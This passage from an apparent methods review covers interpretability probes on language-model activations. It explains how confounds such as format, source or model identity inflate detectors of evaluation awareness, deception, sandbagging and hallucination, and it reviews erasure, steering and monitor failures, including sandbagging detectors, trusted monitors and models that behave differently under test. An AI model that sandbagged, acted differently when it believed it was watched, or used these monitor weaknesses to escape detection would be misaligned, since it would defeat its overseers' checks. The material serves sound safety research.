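
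A fairer baseline would be a text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe, using the same text the model reads. On HaluBench, it would no longer have the reference answer but could learn the style of the hallucinated answers, so it might score above or below 0.77. The probes' lead of 0.14 therefore shows that they beat one particular text score, but they might not beat a classifier trained on the text.

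### Answers that look wrong

Villuri and colleagues found that an even simpler baseline outperformed their probes. Besides asking models to judge conclusions, they had the models write their own from logical premises, and trained probes to predict which were correct. They compared the probes with a baseline that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, with two stronger language models as judges, the baseline scored 0.947 in transfer tests and the probes scored 0.818. With a more lenient standard of correctness, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837.

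This was because the models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, so a reader could often spot a wrong answer without checking the logic. Adding the activations to the ten features brought no improvement. This is the comparison that Hewitt and colleagues use, and its result is stronger evidence than the difference between the scores.

The choice of labels also mattered. Villuri and colleagues first labelled an answer correct if it shared enough keywords with the expected conclusion. With those labels, the ten features and the probes scored about the same (0.870 and 0.856). The judges then cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%. The keyword label depends partly on surface properties of the answer, so a probe can predict it from any activations that reflect length or completeness. Balancing the training set on topic or source wouldn't fix this, because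 the label measures keyword overlap rather than correctness.

If a probe reads the activations before the model starts its answer, it can't use the visible answer, but it can use question difficulty as a shortcut. At that position, four features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every probe in the transfer tests.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues avoided these problems by supplying the conclusions and asking for a one-word verdict on each. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200, half of which were invalid. Its answers therefore contained no information about validity, but a probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it hadn't seen in training.

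This apparently hidden knowledge can also be detected from the model's logits, the scores it assigns to each possible next token before choosing one. Villuri and colleagues subtracted the logit for NO from the logit for YES, and this margin reached an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe or training. The margin was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model always answered YES, but it tended to be larger for valid ones. On average it was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes.

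Changing only the cut-off for the margin recovered much of the lost accuracy. When Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cut-off and tested it on held-out structures, as they did the probe, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. The median margin worked equally well as a cut-off and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid.

How much credit the probe deserves depends on which of these predictors one compares it with:

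| Predictor of validity for Qwen3-0.6B | AUROC |
|---|---|
| General-purpose text encoder | 0.642 |
| Word overlap between conclusion and premises | 0.759 |
| Probe with the premises removed | 0.817 |
| Probe with another item's premises | 0.828 |
| Margin between YES and NO | 0.887 |
| Probe with the full input | 0.964 |

Comparison with the two simple text predictors suggests that validity is much easier to read from the model than from the text with these methods. As before, the probes without the right premises show that a conclusion's plausibility accounts for much of the signal. But even when another item's premises keep the prompt looking normal, the score stays well below the full probe's 0.962 in the same comparison, so the full probe also used the match between premises and conclusion. The text encoder evidently missed most of the plausibility, and anyone who compared the probe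 with the encoder alone would have attributed all of it to the probe's reading of the logic.

The margin tests whether a researcher needs the hidden activations or can use the model's output alone. The probe outscored the margin by 0.076 for the smallest model, 0.010 for the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 for the 8-billion one. Even these small leads may be useful, since the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong. On the ant task, where the statement alone gave no clue to the answer, the small model's margin scored 0.587 on short paths and the probe scored 0.704.

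Unlike a text score, the margin comes from inside the model. It is a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, with weights that the model learned in its own training. A probe that only matches the margin therefore still reads something the model worked out, although the researcher could have read it more cheaply from the output. (Whether a deception probe should get credit for restating the model's confidence depends on whether confidence counts as a confound.)

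### What a matched baseline proves

Suppose a text classifier and a probe both reach an AUROC of 0.98. The probe might have learned the same word patterns as the classifier, or the model might have checked each statement and represented the result. Either would produce the same score, because a model that detects falsehood will also do well on a set where the wording gives falsehood away. The match shows that the probe's result is redundant with the visible text on those examples, but it doesn't show that internal evidence is absent. Villuri and colleagues make the same point about their free-form answers, where the design couldn't establish what the activations contained beyond the answer's surface.

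Examples like the 100 mismatched prompts in the running example are more informative because the two explanations predict different results on them. If the probe gets them right and the text classifier doesn't, the probe has picked up information that the classifier missed. If both get them wrong, the probe has probably learned the format.

A strong enough baseline can also make every probe look useless. The stronger language models that judged Villuri and colleagues' free-form answers agreed with each other on at least 99% of them. If a researcher used such a judge as the text baseline for the logic task, a probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model might well add nothing. But the small model's activations would be the same, and it would still have its own representation of validity. The judge's score matters to a researcher who wants a detector that takes little compute, but it is little help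 in learning what the small model represents.

The rule of crediting only the excess over a baseline can also be too strict for evaluation awareness. If a model correctly infers that it is being tested because the prompt contains the word "benchmark", the rule gives it no credit, since a word classifier would match it perfectly. The rule works best for testing claims that the activations reveal something the text doesn't make obvious, and for deciding whether a probe is worth running.

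### Subtracting a known confound

The usual way to adjust for a known confound is to predict each entry of the activations from it, subtract the prediction, and train the probe on what remains. If the confound is format, benchmark and casual prompts then have the same average in every entry.

Regressing out the confound can also remove part of the target signal. In the two-channel calculation, the target channel was $x_1 = T + \varepsilon_1$, and format $C$ agreed with the target in 90% of prompts. Format has no effect on that channel, but regressing $x_1$ on format alone gives a slope of 0.8 because format predicts the target. Subtracting $0.8C$ leaves only a fifth of the signal in the prompts where format and target agree. Accuracy on data like the training set falls to 62%, compared with 84% for the balanced probe.

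Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, avoids this by fitting target and confound together. For each feature $x_j$, the regression on the training set is

$$x_j = \mu_j + \beta_{jT}\,T + \beta_{jC}\,C + \text{noise}$$

and the adjustment subtracts only $\beta_{jC}\,C$ from the training and test features. It doesn't need the test labels, but it does need each test example's value of $C$. In the example, the regression finds no effect of format on the target channel and leaves that channel unchanged. It removes format from the other channel, and the probe's weights become proportional to (2, 0), exactly as they do with a balanced training set.

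Chaibub Neto argues that balancing the training data can fail to remove a confound's influence on predictions, because it changes the classifier's weights but not the test features. If those features depend on the confound, the predictions can too, and accuracy then changes when the relationship between the confound and the label shifts.

In the earlier example of a format leak, the balanced probe was 91% accurate where format and target agree and 67% accurate where they disagree. Its overall accuracy is therefore 89% if format and target agree in 90% of test prompts, but only 70% if they agree in 10%. The joint regression subtracts format from both channels before they reach the probe, and accuracy stays at 84% however often format and target agree.

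Chaibub Neto tested the adjustment on images of handwritten digits. In training, low digits were mostly green and high digits mostly red, with 98% of images following this rule. In the test sets, the share following it ranged from 98% down to 10%. The unadjusted network's accuracy fell steadily as that share dropped, while the adjusted features gave stable accuracy. A network trained on balanced data did better than the unadjusted one, but its accuracy still fell under larger shifts. Where the colour rule still held in the test set, the adjustment lowered accuracy because colour was a useful clue.

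The comparison with balancing has a flaw, however. Chaibub Neto filled the rare combinations of digit and colour by making 24 randomly rotated copies of each of the 600 images in them, but he did not rotate the images in the common combinations. As a result, an upright red image in the balanced set was usually a high digit, and a rotated red image a low one. Colour and rotation together predicted the label for 98% of the images, although neither did so alone. If the network could detect the rotation, it could still have used colour to classify the upright test images. The two-channel calculation supports the general argument, but the experiment can't show how much a properly balanced network would have lost.

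Adjustment is also harder to apply to probes. Chaibub Neto adjusts the last layer of a network trained on the task itself, where it is reasonable to assume a linear relationship between features and labels. That assumption may not hold for a language model's frozen activations. If they contain the XOR of target and format, the researcher can estimate that effect in training but can't subtract it from a test prompt's activations without knowing the label.

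### Two biases in brain decoding

Researchers who decode brain scans also train classifiers on thousands of internal measurements, often with few examples. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from structural scans of 217 people. Because men have larger brains on average, the researchers wanted to know how well a classifier could predict gender from local differences in structure rather than overall brain size. They tried to control for brain size with subsampling and with confound regression, but both methods gave misleading scores.

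Subsampling kept 117 people for one type of scan and 131 for the other, chosen so that brain size no longer correlated significantly with gender. Accuracy rose for many of the classifiers, even though having less data and losing a useful predictor should have lowered it. Snoek and colleagues found that the people they removed were harder to classify from the scans than those they kept. In one simulated dataset, the classifier got 75% of the removed cases wrong but only 20% of the retained ones. They had picked that dataset because subsampling raised its score the most (from 0.589 to 0.801), so it illustrates the mechanism clearly but overstates its typical size.

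Balancing on brain size can make a sample easier to classify by gender when brain size and the other features are both correlated with gender but have little correlation with each other overall. Men with smaller brains then tend to have more typically male values on the other features. Balancing keeps these men and drops many of the men with larger brains.

Drawing randomly from the four cells in the running example is safer than matching on length, because a random draw doesn't favour easy prompts within a cell. If chat messages are usually short, a length-matched set will contain an unusually large share of long ones, which may differ from ordinary messages in other ways. The researcher can also run the finished probe on the discarded prompts and compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the retained prompts, cell by cell.

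Confound regression had the opposite problem. When Snoek and colleagues regressed brain size out of the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, accuracy fell below chance in many analyses. In simulated data with 1,000 features, no real signal and a confound identical to the label, accuracy fell to 0%.

This happens because, when the confound is identical to the label, the regression forces every feature to have the same average in both classes across the whole dataset. Suppose the positive class averages 0.01 higher on some feature in the 90% of the data used for training. It must then average 0.09 lower in the remaining 10% for the overall averages to match. The classifier learns the small difference in the training data, but the difference always has the opposite sign in the test data. With thousands of features, these reversals add up. Probes often have more dimensions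 than examples, so a researcher who adjusts all the activations before splitting the data can run into the same problem and wrongly conclude that the activations contain no signal.

Fitting the regression on the training part alone and applying the same coefficients to the test part removed this bias. Accuracy on the real scans was then lower than without adjustment but still above chance. The preprint concludes that only this method controls for confounds appropriately. The journal version, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* (2019), limits the claim to the methods tested. The regression included only the confound, so some of the drop in accuracy may reflect lost information about gender, as in the calculation where the target channel kept only a fifth of its signal.

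Researchers can also check whether an adjustment worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares regression against undersampling and oversampling as ways to control for two confounds, sex and recruitment site. For each method, it tests whether the scans predict sex and site, and whether sex and site predict the drinking label. In the same way, a probe researcher could train a second probe to predict format from the adjusted activations. A high score would mean the regression had left some format information in them.

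### Shuffling labels within each format

A restricted permutation test estimates how high a score the confound could produce by itself, without changing the activations. Chaibub Neto, in the earlier paper on permutations, shuffles the labels only among examples with the same value of the confound. In the original 1,000 prompts, the researcher would shuffle the 450 "evaluation" and 50 "deployment" labels among the benchmark-format prompts, and do the same for the casual ones. Format would still predict the label with 90% accuracy, but the shuffle would remove the link between the label and everything else in the activations.

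The researcher retrains the probe after each shuffle and records its score on test labels shuffled in the same way. If the real probe scores no higher than most of the retrained probes, format can explain its result.

Chaibub Neto gives three simulated examples, scored by AUROC. With a strong confound and a real signal, the shuffled scores were close to 0.9 and the real classifier scored about 0.98, higher than in any of 10,000 shuffles. With a moderately strong confound and no real signal, the classifier scored about 0.75, which would have looked respectable without the test, but so did many of the shuffled versions (p = 0.59). Without confounding, the shuffled scores centred on 0.5 and the classifier scored above 0.8.

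Chaibub Neto also uses the shuffled scores to estimate what the classifier would have scored without the confound:

$$m_c = (m_o - a^{*})\,\frac{s^{**}}{s^{*}} + a^{**}$$

Here $m_o$ is the observed score, $a^{*}$ and $s^{*}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores after restricted shuffling, and $a^{**}$ and $s^{**}$ are the same quantities after ordinary shuffling. If restricted shuffling gives 0.85 on average, ordinary shuffling gives 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal, an observed AUROC of 0.95 is corrected to 0.60. The corrected score may be well below what the probe would reach on a balanced test set, because when the confound alone gives 0.90, even a perfect probe can score only 0.10 higher.

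For a confound such as length, the researcher shuffles within bins. If the bins are too wide, differences in length within a bin can still make the probe look better than the shuffled versions.

The test also doesn't work on a fully confounded dataset. In Devbunova's standard comparison, every benchmark-format prompt is an evaluation, so shuffling within formats changes nothing and every score comes out the same apart from randomness in training. Joint regression also fails here, because it can't separate the effect of format from the effect of context when the two always match. Her crossed set solves this problem for format but not for source. Adjusting for source would have required at least some sources that supplied both evaluations and deployment prompts.

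### Editing a trained probe

Researchers can also remove the confound after training. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, trained probes on short professional biographies to distinguish professors from nurses. In the training set, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so a probe could use gender as easily as profession. The test set contained all four combinations of gender and profession.

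They gave each feature of a sparse autoencoder a score for its influence on the probe:

$$I = (d \cdot P)(\bar{a}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{a}_{\text{neg}})$$

where $d$ is the feature's direction in the activations, $P$ holds the probe's weights, and the bracket is the difference in the feature's average activity between the two classes. A feature scores highly if it points along the probe's direction and is also more active in one class than the other.

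Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged, from texts that activated the most influential features, whether each feature related to profession or gender. Karvonen and colleagues set the features unrelated to profession to zero and tested the probe again without retraining it. They also tried a faster version that skips the judge and picks the features with the most influence on a separate gender probe.

They report the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

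$$S = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe were 60% accurate, the ideal one 95% and the edited one 80%, the score would be 0.57. In both models they tested, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the edits improved accuracy on the balanced test set.

Two of the four combinations of profession and gender were missing from the training set, so joint regression and restricted permutations would both have failed. The edit can separate profession from gender where the labels can't, because it uses outside information about what each feature means. Its success depends on that information. After Karvonen and colleagues refined the judge's instructions, its agreement with hand labels was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect)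 of 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender. The judge also sometimes missed a feature's connection to a concept. There is also no clear rule for how many features to remove.

The study was designed to compare sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't establish how the method would perform against a balanced training set. The judgement would probably be harder for evaluation awareness than for gender. A feature that responds to multiple-choice questions is a format feature, but the model may also use it to recognise tests, in which case removing it would remove part of the target. The researcher would still need prompts from all four cells to check whether the edit had helped, but far fewer than they would need to train a probe.

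## The case for intervention: decodable information may go unused

Even if Devbunova's crossed probe identified the context correctly in every cell and on new sources, the model might still treat evaluation and deployment prompts alike. People who stress this point want researchers to change the signal inside the model and measure the effect on its output.

### Properties that the task didn't need

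*Probing the Probing Paradigm* shows that models can store information their training task doesn't call for. Ravichander and colleagues trained sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a list of numbers, on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (follows, contradicts or neither). In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They then froze the encoders and trained probes to distinguish past from present tense in other sentences.

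For one type of encoder, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the encoder had trained on the same number of pairs of mixed tense. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the information came from the word embeddings, the ready-made lists of numbers for each word that the encoders started with. With random starting values instead, the accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8% but remained nearly the same.

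Ravichander and colleagues also tried an artificial task in which an encoder judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, so its presence was unrelated to the answer. A probe could still detect it well above chance, though less well in smaller encoders. All these networks are tiny by current standards, so the percentages don't transfer to language models, but the general finding probably does, because a model trained to predict all kinds of text has to store many properties that any particular answer doesn't need.

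### Erasing a property

If a model uses a property, removing it from the activations should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google, in four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction $\hat{w}$ that the classifier uses, by replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (\hat{w}\cdot h)\,\hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ has length 1.
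3. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until a classifier does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how well it predicts words.

Any large change to the activations might damage the model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. In the results below, the model's input included the word it had to predict, which is why its accuracy starts so high.

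| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |

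Part of speech clearly matters here, since removing it reduced accuracy far more than removing random directions did. A probe could also identify where phrases start quite well (guessing would give 59%), but removing that information didn't reduce accuracy. The comparison is almost useless for grammatical role because BERT has only 768 dimensions at each layer, and even the random removal destroyed most of the information it needed.

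Whether a model uses decodable information also depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from the model, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

They added a second control to check whether the procedure also removes properties correlated with the intended one. They gave the model the true value of the erased property and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech. It returned only to 73.8% for grammatical role, so erasing that property had also removed other useful information.

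If erasing a property doesn't change a model's behaviour, that doesn't prove the model ignores the property, because it may have the information in another form. When Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Erasing it after the seventh layer lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The method removes only what a linear classifier can read, so later layers can rebuild the property from what is left. A researcher who erases evaluation awareness at one layer and sees no change in behaviour should therefore check whether a probe can read it at later layers.

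### When a probe erases the wrong thing

Erasure relies on a probe to find the property, but the probe can detect something else instead. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to detect whether one sentence contradicts another. They used only pairs whose second sentence had no negation words such as "no" or "never", so the model did not need to represent negation for the task. They then trained probes for negation on datasets that varied in how strongly negation correlated with contradiction.

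When negation and contradiction were independent, the probe was about 50% accurate, which correctly suggested that the activations held no information about negation. As the two became more correlated, the probe could predict negation from information about contradiction, so its accuracy rose above chance even though the activations did not encode negation itself.

Kumar and colleagues next ran the erasure procedure on classifiers they had trained not to use the erased property, so erasure should have left the classifiers unchanged. On MultiNLI, erasure with any correlated probing set reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing, and on two collections of tweets accuracy fell below 60%. A researcher using amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifiers relied on properties they had never used. Accuracy did not collapse on any of the three collections when the probing set was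 balanced.

Restoring the true property wouldn't reliably expose the mistake. If the property and the output agree in 90% of examples, a model given the true property can get back to 90% accuracy even when the erasure has destroyed everything else it needs.

The two-channel model from the start shows what balance contributes. Suppose a model's behaviour depends only on format, so that it answers tersely when the format channel $x_2$ is positive and chattily when it is negative. Noise aside, terse answers go with benchmark format, and the behaviour matches the format in 84% of cases. A researcher now tries to erase "evaluation" with the unbalanced probe, whose weights were (2, 1.18). What remains in the format channel is

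$$0.74\,x_2 - 0.44\,x_1$$

where $x_1$ is the target channel. On prompts where format and target agree, the behaviour now matches the format in only 64% of cases, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had been using its information about evaluation. Erasing the balanced probe's direction, (2, 0), leaves the figure at 84%.

Intervening along a random direction wouldn't reveal the error. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, that direction would barely overlap with the format channel, so behaviour would stay the same and the false result would look specific to evaluation. Supporters of balanced training sets can fairly reply that balance has to come first, because an intervention along a confounded direction is confounded too.

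But balance doesn't guarantee a clean direction. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can rely on a correlated feature even when the target channel alone would classify every example correctly. Their proof covers probes that maximise the margin, the distance between the boundary and the nearest examples, as logistic regression tends to do on perfectly separable data. The correlation then has to hold only among the examples nearest the boundary, which can happen in a crossed set with equal cells:

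| Cell | Target channel | Format channel |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-format evaluations | 1 | 1 |
| Casual evaluations | 3 | −1 |
| Casual deployment | −1 | −1 |
| Benchmark-format deployment | −3 | 1 |

Format is independent of the label, and the sign of the target channel always gives the correct label. Using the target channel alone puts the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary, while weighting both channels equally puts every example at a distance of 1.41, so the probe gives format as much weight as the target. The difference between class means is the safer direction here because it gives format no weight.

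Repeated erasure is also risky. In an artificial task, Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to detect number words and then erased sentence length, which the classifier didn't use. After enough steps, its accuracy fell to 50%, even when length and number words were independent. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier depended more on length by the time its accuracy dropped than it had before erasure began. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the property.

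### Pushing and swapping activations

Activation steering adds to a signal instead of removing it. The researcher finds a direction $v$, adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at one or more layers while the model generates its answer, and repeats this for several positive and negative values of $\alpha$. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports an unusually regular response. On 50 test items, an unsteered Llama model's answers derailed 40% of the time, and the rate rose steadily from 0% to 86% as the steering strength increased from −12 to +12. This pattern is unlikely to be an accident, but a direction that mixed the target with format could produce an equally regular one.

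The best direction for reading a property may not be the best one to add to the activations. In the earlier example where format leaks into the target channel, the balanced discriminant has weights (2, −1). The −1 helps cancel the leak, but adding this direction would also push the format channel towards casual wording. The class means differ only in the target channel, so adding their difference would leave the format channel unchanged.

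Pushing a model's activations in a random direction shows how much of an effect comes from the size of the push alone. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of outputs in the category under study by 7 to 8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Relative to that random push, the probe's direction still raised the share by 34 points and lowered it by 25, depending on which way it was applied, at the highest strength. Without the random control, part of the drop would have looked like an effect of the probe's direction.

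A direction for a different property provides a stricter comparison. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that features related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, raised GPT-OSS-20b's evaluation awareness about as much as features related to scheming did. Someone who tested only the scheming features could easily have concluded that evaluation awareness was specially connected to scheming.

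Matched pairs allow another kind of test, in which the researcher swaps activations between two prompts:

1. Run the model on both members of a pair, for instance the same task presented as a test and as a user's request, and record the activations.
2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but replace its activations at a chosen layer and token with those from the second.
3. Let the model continue, and see whether its output moves towards its usual output for the second prompt.
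4. Repeat the swap in the other direction, and between prompts that have the same label.

The inserted activations come from real text, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength for the intervention. But a full swap transfers everything that differs between the two prompts at that point, including length or tone if the prompts aren't well matched. Swapping only the component along a probe's direction narrows the change, but the result depends on whether that direction is right.

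### Steering evaluation awareness

It is easier to learn whether steering changes evaluation awareness in a model whose behaviour under test is known. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. According to Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, this model adds type hints (notes on what kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering towards deployment reduced its use of type hints under test, even when the prompt still contained a cue that the model was being evaluated.

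Hua and colleagues also wrote the 16 matched pairs of prompts used in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each pair, one prompt might mention a real user and the other an AI evaluator. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau averaged the difference in activations over the pairs to get a direction. They added it at one layer at a time while models answered 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At full strength, the added vector was as large as an average activation. GPT-5.4 then rated each output from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness.

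Steering towards evaluation raised the average rating by up to about 1.5 for Qwen3-8B, 0.7 for Olmo3-7B and 0.2 for Olmo3-32B. The effect on Qwen3-32B was irregular, and many of its outputs were empty. Steering towards deployment could hardly lower the ratings, because the unsteered models almost never mentioned a test.

These changes are measured relative to the unsteered model. The study uses random directions to check the probe's accuracy and its correlation with the ratings, and the same check would be just as important for steering with pushes this large. The measured outcome also resembles the wording of the pairs, so a direction built from phrases about evaluators may make words about evaluation more likely without changing whether the model treats the prompt as a test.

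Donnelly and colleagues avoid that second problem by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its reasoning. They then steered it with the direction from the same 16 pairs and, separately, told it in the system prompt whether it was in an evaluation. The table gives the percentage of answers containing the sign:

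| Prompts | No intervention | Pushed towards evaluation | Pushed towards deployment | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 94.3 | 0.0 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 62.1 | 0.2 |

Opposite pushes move the HarmBench and WildChat rates in opposite directions, which general damage to the model wouldn't explain. This is better evidence than the ratings are that the direction affects something the model uses to recognise tests. But on MMLU, one sentence in the prompt removed the sign almost completely, while steering removed it from only about a tenth of the answers, so the direction evidently captures only part of what the model uses.

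The same direction was nearly useless for prediction. Just before the model began its reasoning, the direction's median AUROC for predicting the sign was 0.485 across four collections. Its one high score, 0.931, came from a collection in which the prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Prediction was also weak in the Heidari study, where the correlation between probe scores and ratings never exceeded 0.19 and, for four of the six models, peaked below the level for random directions.

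Steering along a direction can change a model's output even if the direction predicts the model's behaviour poorly. This can happen when ordinary prompts differ very little along that direction. The change made by steering can then be much larger than any natural difference, and the model may respond to it even though its behaviour on ordinary prompts depends on other signals. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that it explains why the model treats one real prompt as a test and another as a request.

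### Overlap with refusal

Steering models away from evaluation awareness often makes them refuse fewer harmful requests. This may be because models refuse when they think they are being tested, or because the steering direction also weakens refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They compared sentences in which a model's reasoning mentioned a test with other sentences from the same reasoning, and looked for the neurons (single entries inside a layer's computation) whose activity differed most. During generation, they fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity on the sentences that didn't mention a test.

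Before the intervention, models mentioned being tested in 12.6–51.8% of responses, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterwards, they did so in at most 1.4%, while fixing the same number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, refusals also fell, even in responses that hadn't mentioned a test before the intervention. The loss of test mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop in refusals.

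Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention but kept the part of the neurons' output that lay along the model's refusal direction. This restored about half of the lost refusals, and the model still rarely mentioned tests. So about half of the apparent effect of evaluation awareness on refusal came through output along the refusal direction, which a plain steering experiment could have changed without anyone noticing. The rest may come from evaluation awareness or from some other overlap.

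When they fixed 30,000 neurons, the score of a separate evaluation-awareness probe fell by 1.98 before the model began to reason. It fell by 1.07 in the matched control, where they fixed random neurons, so more than half of the drop would have occurred whichever neurons they chose.

### What a monitor needs

A probe that only has to raise an alarm needs none of these experiments. If its score reliably predicts deception on the prompts where the operator will use it, the operator can act on the alarm without knowing whether the model uses the same information. Ravichander and colleagues criticise probes only as explanations of how a model does its task, and accept that probes can show what information is available for later use. A probe that reads a by-product of deception that the model doesn't use could make a good monitor, while the direction from the 16 pairs would make a poor one despite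 its effect on behaviour.

Evidence that the model uses the decoded information could still matter to an operator who expects the model to change. Further training might remove information the model doesn't need, and a probe that relies on it to detect deception would then stop working even though the model deceived as often as before. An operator who relies on such a probe has to test it again after every update, on new labelled examples.

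## Does balanced training carry over to new settings?

A monitor will have to handle prompts, and perhaps kinds of deception, that weren't in its training set. People who rely on balancing expect a probe that can't use the known confounds to learn the target itself and recognise it in new settings. Critics expect the probe to learn only how the target appears in the training settings, for example what a model's activations look like when a system prompt tells it to lie. Testing on held-out examples from the same settings can't show which view is right, because the probe would score well either way.

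Detectors of deception and hallucination offer the best test, since researchers have collected many types of lie and error and can train on some types and test on others. Detectors often fail on the types they weren't trained on. This may be because the training data contains a confound that nobody balanced, because the model has no single internal signal for the target, or because many of the labels are wrong. Better balancing would fix only the first of these problems.

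### Detectors that learned who wrote the text

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tried to detect it with classifiers trained on text embeddings rather than model activations. The classifiers caught 89% of the deceptive texts when the honest and deceptive texts came from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model.

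The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote a text. If most deceptive texts come from one model and most honest texts from another, writing style predicts the label, just as format did in the 1,000 prompts. Lin and colleagues confirmed this with an honest-against-honest control, which compares honest texts from two different models. Neither set contains deception, so a deception detector should do no better than chance, but theirs separated the sets with high accuracy.

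The 2% is recall, which depends on the cut-off. A detector that flagged 2% of all texts at random would have the same recall. The detectors were useless at the chosen cut-off, but they may still have ranked deceptive texts slightly above honest ones. An AUROC would be needed to tell.

Lin and colleagues found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, where a trusted model rates how suspicious another model's outputs are. The ratings correlated at −0.66 with correctness, so wrong answers tended to be rated as more suspicious. Such a monitor will catch some sandbagging, because sandbagging produces wrong answers, but it will also flag honest mistakes.

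An alternative method, which compares a model's answers with one another, caught 67% of the sandbagging with a 5% false-positive rate. According to *Same Question, Different Lies*, it works because a model that lacks an ability fails in much the same way across rephrasings of a question, while a model that feigns inability has to choose how to fail and does so inconsistently.

Probes can also learn to tell which model produced the activations. This can happen when a researcher trains a probe on activations from a model fine-tuned to lie and from an honest model, because fine-tuning may have changed many things besides honesty. The researcher can fix this by training on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples from each model.

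### A shortcut through the task

Hallucination detectors had a different shortcut, the type of task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined RAGTruth, one of the collections that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarization, and a data-to-text task in which a model turns structured records into prose. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, compared with 52% of its question-answering responses and 46% of its summaries.

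A rule that labeled every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer faithful reached an AUROC of 0.71. SAPLMA reached 0.70, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that uses attention and other internal measurements, reached 0.73. Within each of the three tasks, ReDeEP scored only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. The data-to-text prompts contain records in JSON, a rigid format, and a logistic regression on the activations could identify these prompts perfectly.

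Training on a single task removes this shortcut, because every example then has the same task type. Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic regression probes this way and tested them on other tasks, where their AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Removing the known confound therefore did not make the probes transfer, but they scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on their own training task, so they had little to transfer. Holding task type constant is also weaker than crossing it with the label, because a probe can learn the XOR of the label and the constant feature, which tracks the label in training but reverses when the feature changes.

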